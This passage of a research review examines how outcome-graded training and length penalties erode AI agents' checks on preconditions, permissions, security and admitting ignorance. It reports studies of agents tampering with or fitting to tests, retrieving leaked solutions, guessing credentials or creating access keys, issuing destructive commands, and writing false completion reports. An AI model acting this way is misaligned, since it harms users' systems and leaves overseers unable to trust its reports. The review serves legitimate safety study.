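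This selective approach saved at most 16.8 percent of tokens. The 20.3 percent given for it in their summary comes from a cruder version, which suppresses every recheck it detects, on one set of problems. On average, the selective approach shortened the reasoning by 8 to 9 percent and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, depending on the model. Suppressing every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11 to 13 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

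These averages give a rough estimate of how large a length penalty must be before training favours dropping rechecks altogether. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the developer deducts reward in proportion to length. Dividing the loss of accuracy by the share of tokens saved gives a break-even deduction of between 0.12 and 0.22 for an answer of ordinary length. If the deduction is larger, a model that never rechecks earns more on average than one that does. This assumes that training a model not to recheck would have the same effect as interrupting it.

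The 80 percent rule suits mathematics benchmarks, where every wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount. It would be a poor rule for an agent about to delete a database, because it accounts for how often a check finds a problem but not for how much harm the check prevents. If the backup exists in 99 of 100 tasks, then 99 percent of past backup checks were unnecessary, and an agent following the rule would skip the next one.

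Confirmatory checks may also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of worked solutions, cutting off each set at a different point, from the first time an answer appeared to the sixth. They kept the total number of tokens equal, so the sets with more reflection contained fewer problems. Training on the longest solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and only 0.3 from later corrections. Removing the checks because they rarely correct anything would therefore have lost the improvement in first answers.

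Selective verification can also add checks where they are most likely to help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used a small model to score each action a coding agent proposed. When the score was low, the system generated alternative actions and the small model chose among them. The system intervened in 3.4 percent of steps, and the share of issues the agent resolved rose from 75.5 to 77.2 percent, at 1.09 times the cost of running without verification. Having the agent compare alternatives at every step cost 3.35 times as much as no verification and did not improve results. The gain from the selective method is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The small model learned from another model's ratings of how well each action advanced the task, so it may not flag an action that advances the task but in rare cases causes damage.

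Both of these systems act on a finished model without changing the agent's own habits, so a developer can adjust or remove either system later. A length penalty applied during training does change those habits.

### How training charges for length

To shorten a model's reasoning, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, give a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, set a target length, and subtract

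λ × (length / target − 1)

from any answer that exceeds the target. With λ at 0.1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens earns 0.95. The program raises λ while the average answer is too long and lowers it when the average falls below the target. In one run λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450.

The reward can never fall below −1, so a long wrong answer scores no lower than a short one. The length penalty therefore affects only correct answers, including those that are correct because the model rechecked them. Li and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, keep groups in which every answer is correct, and use no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under these conditions, a small length penalty can outweigh a rare benefit, as the earlier calculations showed. Li and colleagues did, however, remove problems that a stronger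 model always solved or always failed, which should make all-correct groups less common at the start of training.

In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) multiply the penalty per token by the share of rollouts that solve the problem, so that the model uses fewer tokens on easy problems and saves longer reasoning for hard ones. Average length fell by about half with no significant loss of accuracy, and the trained model used over five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones.

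Increasing the length penalty with the success rate is a sensible way to save computation, but it assumes that extra work is wasted on tasks that usually succeed. A task that fails once in 100 attempts has a success rate of 99 percent and would receive almost the full penalty. The penalty is therefore heaviest on the tasks where a check against a rare failure belongs. With the published settings, it is at most about 0.0016 for an answer of 16,384 tokens, the longest that training allowed. Such a small penalty halving the length is consistent with GRPO magnifying it through division by the standard deviation.

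*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers in its group, and penalizes length more on easy questions. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one length penalty that is more lenient towards long answers and another that changes with the model's accuracy during training.

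Unlike length penalties, limits on turns or tokens do not penalize the agent until it reaches them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* allows 20 turns, including any in which the system cannot read the agent's output. One extra check uses 5 percent of those turns, compared with 0.2 percent of the 500 turns allowed in *CodeMidas*.

The cost of a check then depends on what happens to an attempt that runs over the limit:

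- Mehta and colleagues leave such attempts out of the update, so a check that causes an overrun earns no penalty.
- *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge code, gives attempts that exceed the token budget a reward of zero and keeps them in the update. An overrun then counts against everything the agent did in that attempt, including its checks.
- *Towards Flash Thinking* gives an overlong answer −1, which is less than a wrong answer earns. A model near the limit therefore does better to guess than to finish checking.

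### Whether shortened models check less

Most available measurements show that length penalties reduce checking. Li and colleagues counted words such as "recheck" and "wait" in a small model's answers to competition problems. During training, the count fell from 9.38 to 3.69 per answer, while average length fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. The rate per thousand tokens barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.60. By this rough measure, the penalty reduced checking roughly in proportion to length. *AALC* (2025), which used GPT-4o to identify verification and three other reasoning behaviours, likewise found that all four declined together as answers became shorter.

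However, a model can become briefer without checking less. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the model's reasoning had about as many steps after training as before, but each step used fewer words. The combined share of steps spent on verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards rose from about 11 to 17 percent. The comparison is descriptive and does not show what caused the change.

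The effect on accuracy varied. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model's answers to mathematics problems became 63 percent shorter and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points. A larger model's answers became 38 percent shorter and its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the smaller model gained 3.2 points and the larger one lost 0.6.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss other losses. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models modified to produce shorter outputs with the original models on harmful requests, unanswerable questions and questions in many languages. One method tested, L1, uses reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length. On the small model DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognized as unanswerable from 51.0 percent to between 34.6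 and 36.6 percent. On the larger Qwen3-8B, that share rose slightly, but the share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 68.8 percent to between 58.0 and 58.8 percent.

Simply instructing the models to be concise reduced those shares less, to 48.8 and 63.0 percent respectively. This suggests that the training caused some of the harm beyond the effect of brevity, though the instruction may also have shortened the answers less. Zeng and colleagues also built a shortening method that takes safety into account. It cut reasoning length by 19.3 percent with much smaller losses, so the harm is not an unavoidable result of shorter reasoning.

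Shortening a model's written reasoning could also make it harder for people to see whether the model checked anything. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that shortened reasoning was usually a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. But some methods cut the reasoning by 40 to 65 percent without making it less faithful, and the models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before.

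These studies report averages over benchmark questions, and none of them measures rare failures. The harmful-request test contains 400 prompts, so if shortening caused a serious failure once in 1,000 cases, the test would miss it about two times in three. Nobody appears to have trained agents with and without a length penalty on tasks with a small, known share of hidden hazards, then counted how often they checked for them.

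## Checks the grade cannot see: preconditions, permissions, security and admitting ignorance

Self-testing survives outcome-graded training because it catches mistakes that would lower the grade. Confirming a permission or looking for a security flaw usually doesn't raise the grade. By the earlier calculations, the frequency of such a check should therefore drift when the check has no effect on the reward, and the check should disappear when it lowers the reward. In several studies, agents rarely make these checks after outcome-graded training. But only a few studies counted the same model's checks before training, and the best of those counts concern admissions of ignorance, which are answers rather than actions.

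### Preconditions and permissions

Li and Shi ran the most direct training experiment on outcome-neutral rules. Their system-administration and customer-service tasks had three kinds of rule:

- verify a precondition before acting
- do not repeat a request that has just met with a refusal
- read something before changing it

One set of agents trained with GRPO on task success alone. A second set earned the same outcome reward, but a program also checked every action against the rules, subtracting reward for a violation and adding some for meeting an obligation. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model and five random seeds, although the heading of its chart gives three.

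Both sets of agents learned to solve new tasks of the same kind. The agents trained on success alone broke a rule in nearly every episode, while the others finished nearly all of theirs without a violation. The compliant agents took about as many actions as before, so they did not avoid violations by doing less. Their training also included help beyond the penalty, such as a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour, and the penalty did not work reliably without that help. The experiment therefore compares outcome grading with the penalty and the other help combined.

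Li and Shi repeated the comparison on TerminalBench, where the agent types real commands into a container. Here a violation was a destructive command, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database.

| Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, five seeds | Outcome only | Outcome plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
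| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The agents trained on outcomes alone issued nearly one destructive command for every productive one, while the other agents issued about one for every twenty. Both groups rarely succeeded, and their success rates were similar. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet shown the same effect in a highly capable model.

Li and Shi report no violation rate for the untrained model, but the checks seem to have been mostly missing from the start, since even the agents that eventually complied began training with almost no violation-free episodes. However, a single violation is enough to disqualify an episode. If a model had six chances per episode to break a rule and complied half the time, fewer than 2 percent of its episodes would be violation-free. Outcome-only training could have removed such a partial habit without much change in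 the share of violation-free episodes.

A software-repair experiment in the paper's appendix does report a starting point. An 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode at both the start and the end of outcome-only training. With rewards for running tests and making edits, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. But the model solved almost none of the tasks, so outcome-only GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The task with the unread access file, described earlier, had the same limitation. Neither experiment could have shown training removing a check, because outcome-only training barely changed the model. This may also be partly true of TerminalBench, where the 3.71 figure could be close to the untrained model's rate. Testing whether training removes a check requires tasks that the agent often solves and a check that it already makes before training.

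Outcome grading can teach agents to follow rules that affect the grade. On τ-bench, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, the reward depends on things like whether a customer is eligible for a refund and has confirmed a change. Li and Shi's outcome-only training raised the average reward there from 0.09 to 0.50 in 20 iterations, but we can't tell from the reward which rules the agent learned.

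Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested whether penalising an agent for breaking some rules affects the checks it makes in tasks it has never practised. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks with limited resources. One version of the agent earned reward only for completed work. The other lost 1 from its reward if it broke a rule at any point. Shen then gave both versions a different job, in which they had to prepare a product for release and publish it with valid evidence and approval. During the job, the owner could change the validation rule or replace the approval without changing the product. In one recorded run, both versions made a correct product, but the one rewarded only for completed work published it under the old approval, while the other produced a new report and obtained a new approval first.

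On 32 tasks of this kind, both agents did all the work. The agent trained on work alone finished without a violation in 53.1 percent of attempts, and the one trained with the penalty in 89.1 percent. In a harder version, where receiving the approval created new obligations, the rates were 27.1 and 62.5 percent, while the agents scored 0.992 and 0.998 for work done. Shen also moved the changing-evidence tasks to other settings, including warehouses and financial settlement, and found gaps of 12.5 to 50 percentage points. A grader that scored only the finished work would have rated the two agents about equally.

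These gaps are evidence of spillover, since neither agent had trained on release tasks. The gaps alone don't show whether the penalty made one agent careful or the work-only reward made the other careless. Shen's training tasks also gave the agent extra reward for exceeding its limits, which encourages rule-breaking more than a neutral reward would.

### Admitting ignorance

The clearest evidence that outcome-graded training can remove a check is still the loss of "I don't know" answers that Shi and colleagues measured. They trained four models (Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 problems. After training, every model refused less often on all three test sets: 600 unanswerable word problems, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, and 246 competition problems altered to have no answer.

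Shi and colleagues report that the refusal rate fell by more than 80 percent in some cases. This is a relative figure. By the same measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's drop from 30 to 8 percent on the word problems is a fall of 73 percent. Even before training, the models refused at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average, although every prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

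To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues mixed unanswerable problems into training. OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote these problems by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague, or introducing a similar flaw. Two of the researchers judged about 87 percent of the changes in a sample correct, so training on the new data presumably also penalized some right answers. The next table compares standard training with training in which a tenth of the problems were unanswerable. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

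| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models ended up refusing far more often than they had before any training. Accuracy on the three other mathematics sets changed by no more than 4 percentage points. The AMC losses look larger, but that set has only 40 problems, so 8 points is about three problems, even though Shi and colleagues averaged over eight runs. The accuracy loss grew with the share of unanswerable problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent and Llama's from about 36 to 25 percent.

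The remedy failed on the smallest model when unanswerable problems made up 10 percent of the training set, but worked at 30 percent. At 1 percent, it did little for any of the models. This result comes closest to measuring how common a hazard must be in training before a model learns to check for it, but it covers only one kind of check and one algorithm.

The models may have failed at 1 percent because 400 problems gave them too few chances to learn. Refusing may also have earned less reward than attempting an answer, because the models could not reliably tell which problems were unanswerable. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90 percent of unanswerable problems and 5 percent of ordinary ones, and the model solves half of the ordinary problems that show it. If 1 percent of all problems are unanswerable, only 15 percent of the problems with the sign are unanswerable. Refusing those with the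 sign then earns an average reward of 0.15, while attempting them earns 0.42. If 10 percent of all problems are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.67 and attempting earns 0.17. A model with an unreliable detector can therefore get more reward by ignoring a hazard when it is rare and responding to it when it is more common.

The restored caution also extended beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99 percent of the unanswerable factual questions after the modified training, compared with 9 percent after standard training. But all five sets of answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the tests could not show whether the model also refused many factual questions it could have answered.

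*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or points out what is missing, which is less strict than requiring the exact phrase "I don't know". A judge model classified the responses and was right on 88 percent of a hand-labelled sample. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from.

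That widely quoted figure is poor evidence about outcome grading, since both models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models. Kirichenko and colleagues found better evidence in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and then preference data (judgments of which of two answers is better), but declined during the third, which used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check the model had followed. The results were consistent at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison supports Shi and colleagues' finding with different training data and a broader measure. However, the first stage also did harm, because training on example answers sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked necessary context.

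Some models seem to notice that a question has no answer and then answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final responses. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports signs that reasoning models recognize unanswerable questions partway through their reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven finished reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the reasoning models tended to abstain less. The reasoning models identified missing information early, yet reasoned for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. An agent with this fault would look for the backup, find none, and delete the database anyway, so counting how often it looked would not reveal the problem.

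The same paper found that rewarding efficient reasoning made models abstain more, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that one length-control method made a small model worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Both results could be right. If a model notices early that a fact is missing, shorter reasoning leaves it less room to invent that fact, but if it needs a long search to notice, shorter reasoning may end the search too soon.

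In a later training study, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On a question that has an answer, refusing then earns more on average than guessing whenever the model's chance of being right is below 10 percent. They also made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. With rewards based only on the final response, Qwen3-4B's refusals on altered competition problems rose from 5.5 to 78.1 percent, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 62.5 to 55.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because their training data was of lower quality than the data Qwen3-4B had learned from originally. More caution does not always mean worse mathematics, since Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL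 went from 40.6 to 82.0 percent on refusals while its AIME accuracy rose from 49.2 to 66.6 percent.

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 5.0 percent, and its correct answers fell from 2.7 to 0.7 percent. Wang and colleagues observed that models learn to refuse much faster than they learn new facts. All of their training rewarded refusals, so the study tests a remedy and does not show what ordinary outcome grading removes.

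A bare refusal also does little for someone who could supply the missing information. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that also depends on whether it correctly identifies what is missing. The trained model abstained and clarified better than the model they started from and still performed strongly on answerable questions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking for a missing premise, less for an answer that states its assumption, and less still for a refusal. It penalizes unsupported assumptions.

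### Security when the grade covers only function

A program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in, so functional tests are not enough to find vulnerabilities. A program that does nothing but return a fixed value can pass security tests, because it may never reach the vulnerable operation. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts a program as useful only if it passes both the functional and the security tests.

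Functional and security tests give very different results for current agents. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran already trained models on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks with separate tests of each kind. In the coding tool OpenCode, GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93.0 percent of tasks and the security standard on 28.5 percent, so at least 64.5 percent of all attempts were functional but insecure. If a developer had used the functional standard as the reward, at least 69 percent of the rewarded attempts would have contained a flaw that the security tests could detect.

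The gap was similar for other models. Averaged over three coding tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 81.9 percent of tasks on function and 20.8 percent on security, and GPT-5.4 mini passed 44.1 and 12.4 percent. GPT-5.4 passed an average of 77.6 percent of the individual security tests, so many of the insecure programs may have had only one or two weaknesses. We would expect this pattern if agents wrote generally sound code and occasionally left out a check, but it does not show that this is what happened.

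*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) suggests another cause of insecure code. As tasks grew from single functions to whole modules, functional completion fell for every model, but security did not. At the largest scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's implementations were secure nearly a third of the time. The paper proposes that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original vulnerable version, whereas one building a whole module chooses its own checks. An insecure program may therefore result from imitation or ignorance as well as from a skipped check.

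These results show which programs a function-only reward would reinforce, but they don't measure the effect of training on that reward. Le and colleagues trained two small coding models with GRPO, but every version of their reward included a security score. No study appears to have trained a coding agent on functional tests alone and counted, before and after, how often it validates inputs, checks access rights and tests for known attacks. The result of such an experiment is hard to predict, since the extra self-testing that Ye and colleagues observed might extend to security, or the agent might concentrate on the inputs that functional tests cover.

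### Why scoring results also hides the problem in evaluation

Developers who grade only results in training often do the same in testing, so they overlook the same checks both times. Suppose an agent confirmed that a backup existed in 90 percent of tasks before training and does so in 40 percent afterwards. If the backup is missing in 1 percent of tasks, the expected number of data losses in a 500-task evaluation rises from 0.5 to 3. About one in five of these evaluations would still record at most one loss for the trained agent. The command log would show checks falling from 450 to 200.

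In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempted and completed rule violations separately in two already trained models. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade customers to split larger sums into smaller transfers. One version of the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a violation in 82 percent of runs and completed one in 41 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk.

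Completed violations were probably half as common as attempts because the bank blocked transfers in half of the runs. There were 50 runs of this kind in each version of the bank, or 100 in total. If the model attempted a violation in 82 percent of the runs in each version, and succeeded whenever the bank allowed it, there would be exactly 41 completed violations. The conclusion still holds, since the number of completed violations depends on the bank's controls as well as on the agent.

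In training, an agent that tries something forbidden, is blocked, and then finishes the task another way can still earn full marks, losing at most a turn. If it later works in a system without the block, the same attempt succeeds. The deletion at PocketOS went through an interface that lacked the dashboard's delay.

An agent's statements do not reliably show how it will act. Llama 3.1 never recommended a prohibited transfer when it had no tools, but with tools and the same rules, it attempted or completed such a transfer in 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B never broke the rules on plain requests but did on 76 percent of ambiguous ones, so testing with only one type of prompt could make either model look safer than it is.

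*SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested 13 finished models on 716 coding tasks. Its scoring separates safe completions from harmful ones, in which the agent finishes the task but does damage on the way. Both could get full marks on an ordinary test of the finished work. In 186 of the tasks, the request was harmless and nobody was attacking the system, but an unsafe shortcut was available. In one, the agent could free up space either by moving indexed files or by a quicker method that might delete a cache other people were using. Across the 186 tasks, 68.3 percent of runs included a safety violation. On 241 tasks where a file in the workspace contained a warning or some other sign of danger, the figure was 82.5 percent.

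These percentages exclude runs in which the model was incapable of the task or refused unnecessarily. They also come from tasks that Hu and colleagues built around a hazard, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary work. A more capable model is not necessarily safer, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or refused unnecessarily in 13.8 percent of runs, down from 26.1 percent for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate was 79.6 percent, up from 72.4 percent. An evaluation that measured only task completion would show the improvement but miss the higher violation rate.

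Testing a model by asking it directly to break a rule can be just as misleading. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, placed eight finished models in simulated economic jobs with legal and ethical constraints. Each model broke a constraint in between 10.1 and 29.5 percent of its actions when nobody asked for a violation. The contrast was sharpest for a limit on how much of a portfolio an agent could hold in one position. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user asked them to, but when they had only a target for returns, one exceeded it in 92 percent of cases and another in 94 percent.

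A test that directly asked the models to break the rule would therefore have given them all perfect scores. The models could evidently recognize the rule when a request drew attention to it, but some did not apply it to trades they had chosen themselves. Ling and colleagues scored the trades automatically against the limit, so the scores do not show whether an agent failed to check its position or checked and exceeded the limit anyway. A larger position may also have helped the agent reach its target, in which case respecting the limit would have lowered its performance.

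## Checks that would cost the agent its reward

Some checks lower the agent's grade by correctly stopping it from finishing a task. Suppose the backup is missing in 1 percent of database tasks, the agent has no permission to make a new one, and the grade depends only on whether the database ends up clean. An agent that stops when it finds no backup fails those tasks and averages 0.99, while one that never checks passes them all and averages 1.

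Training steadily pushes the agent to drop a check that would lose it the reward, even if extra steps carry no penalty, whereas a check that doesn't affect the grade only drifts in frequency. In a group of eight rollouts on a task with no backup, if four agents check for one and stop, they get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1. In the other 99 percent of tasks, every rollout passes and gives no signal, so the only signal about the check favors dropping it.

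The agent loses reward because it stopped, not because it checked for the backup. But all actions in the rollout share one advantage, so training makes the command that checked less likely, along with the decision to stop. The result could be an agent that no longer checks, or one that checks and proceeds whatever it finds.

If an agent's program fails a test, the agent can repair the program, but it can also delete the test or rewrite it to expect the wrong answer. This is reward hacking if the grader then passes the work. The incentive to tamper with tests is strongest on tasks that the agent cannot do honestly. If seven of eight rollouts fail honestly and one passes by weakening a test, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheating rollout therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, and each honest one gets −0.38.

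For this to happen, at least one rollout has to try the shortcut. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a neutral prompt and no way to edit the tests, and found shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of its 4,000 attempts at programming problems. At that rate, about 7 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one. The grader also has to accept the result. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent may delete one failing test and still fail another. Outcome grading discourages shortcuts that fail, like any other failed work, and keeps those that succeed.

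### How often agents take shortcuts in coding training

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system for training coding agents inside the tools that software developers use. Before they added defences, agents edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent of cases. Agents also read the repository's history, which can contain the correct fix, in 4.6 to 20.5 percent, and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9 percent. In another 2.5 percent, the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the grade did not depend on the agent's work.

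An agent may edit a test file for legitimate reasons rather than to cheat. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents changed test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A narrower search found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case in which an agent's work passed while the original tests failed.

Du and colleagues now withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them. Editing a test no longer affects the grade, so training should stop reinforcing the habit, though it should do little to remove it either.

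*The Verification Horizon* compares the pass rates of attempts with different suspicious behaviours. The Qwen Team first removed later changes from the repositories' history and cut off network access where tasks did not need it, then used an automated review of attempts by its model Qwen-Turbo.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
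| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the work to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Interfering with the grading setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviours that brought in a fix from outside were associated with a higher pass rate. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its defences had reduced the gains from the other behaviours. That may be right, but the comparison pools easy and hard tasks, and agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck. If tampering occurred only on tasks where honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, GRPO would reinforce tampering with a 47 percent pass rate over honest attempts at the same tasks, even though that rate would be well below the overall average.

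The same paper offers more direct evidence that training can increase shortcuts. The Qwen Team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo without monitoring its behaviour, then tested it on three sets of software repair tasks. On average, 28.6 percent of attempts passed using a suspected shortcut and 40.2 percent passed without one, so about two in five passes were suspect. During training, the ordinary pass rate could stay high or even rise while the rate of passes without a suspected shortcut fell sharply towards the end, so a developer who looked only at the grade would have missed the problem. A monitored run, which penalized shortcuts, avoided this decline.

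Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives much lower figures for successful cheating. A classifier looked for training episodes in which the model tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether the attempt earned reward. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes in the environments that recent models shared.

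These rates are not comparable with the Qwen Team's, because the environments and definitions differ. But the gap between attempts and successes makes sense under outcome grading. A search for a leaked answer that finds nothing usually leaves the grade unchanged, so training does little to discourage it. This bad habit can survive for the same reason as the good habit of checking for a backup that turns out to be in place.

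### Tasks with no permitted solution

Anthropic also describes training tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules. Some tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface began at a login screen, but the instructions gave no password. An agent that reported the problem and stopped would not have completed the task. Agents that guessed common passwords, or in more extreme cases created new access keys, could get further, and training favoured this behaviour.

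Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks in environments that had not had this fault during training. Every production Claude model it tested looked for or guessed credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20 percent of attempts. The behaviour is therefore widespread in such situations, but the tests can't show how much of it came from the faulty tasks, because no version of Mythos 5.1 was trained without them.

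An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic had tested the environments for such openings, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them. It temporarily removed the affected environments from future training and added tasks that discourage hacking. The results of Shi and colleagues on unanswerable mathematics problems suggest that developers could also keep tasks with no permitted solution and reward the agent for saying that there is none.

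### False reports of checking

A false report can raise the reward only if the report affects the grade. When the grade comes only from hidden tests, the agent's closing message has no effect on it, so falsely claiming that everything works earns no more than admitting that it doesn't. Because such a grader doesn't directly reward false reports, they are closer to the case of neglect, and any increase in them would have to come from drift or from spillover from other trained behavior.

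A grader that reads an agent's report can reward a false claim in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose report presented a robustness check based on 30 annotated passages from one text and 14 from another, although the agent's code contained no such check. The language model that graded the report gave it full marks on every dimension.

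There is some evidence that training reinforces this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the output of software tools. The model learned to add assurances of success to that output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate. But some judges are harder to fool. In other tests the paper cites, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

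Published rates of false reporting range from a fraction of a percent to more than half, mainly because they measure different things:

- Yang and colleagues examined one report from each of 435 real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of them.
- Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18 percent of training episodes on a shared set of environments. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.
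- Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), drawing on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives rates of dishonest summaries of failing coding sessions. The rate was 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.

Sonnet 4.6 appears in both sets of Anthropic's figures, and its rate in the shared training environments was 0.46 percent. The summary test uses sessions in which something has gone wrong, whereas most training episodes may contain no failure to hide. For a check that seldom finds a problem, it is more useful to measure how often the agent reports the problems it finds, because an average over all sessions can make a model look honest when it has rarely had a reason to lie.

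Few of the false reports that Yang and colleagues studied involved invented checks. In a separate sample of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 6.2 percent misreported the outcome of a check, while 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but the tests didn't check where the changes were sent, and the agent had sent them to the wrong repository.

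*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also found that agents can run tests reliably and still overclaim. The two agents whose commands were readable ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps, but the study confirmed 13 cases of overclaiming across all four agents.

Errors in agents' reports tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Training that rewarded claims of success would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would an agent that is too optimistic.

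In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) present results suggesting that much of the problem is optimism. They had nine frontier models carry out long chains of programming requests and labelled 2,157 of the final reports. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported completion and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Steps with such a report failed 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent of all steps, so the report was only weak evidence that the step had succeeded. The share of these reports that were wrong ranged from 26 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82 percent for Grok 4.7.

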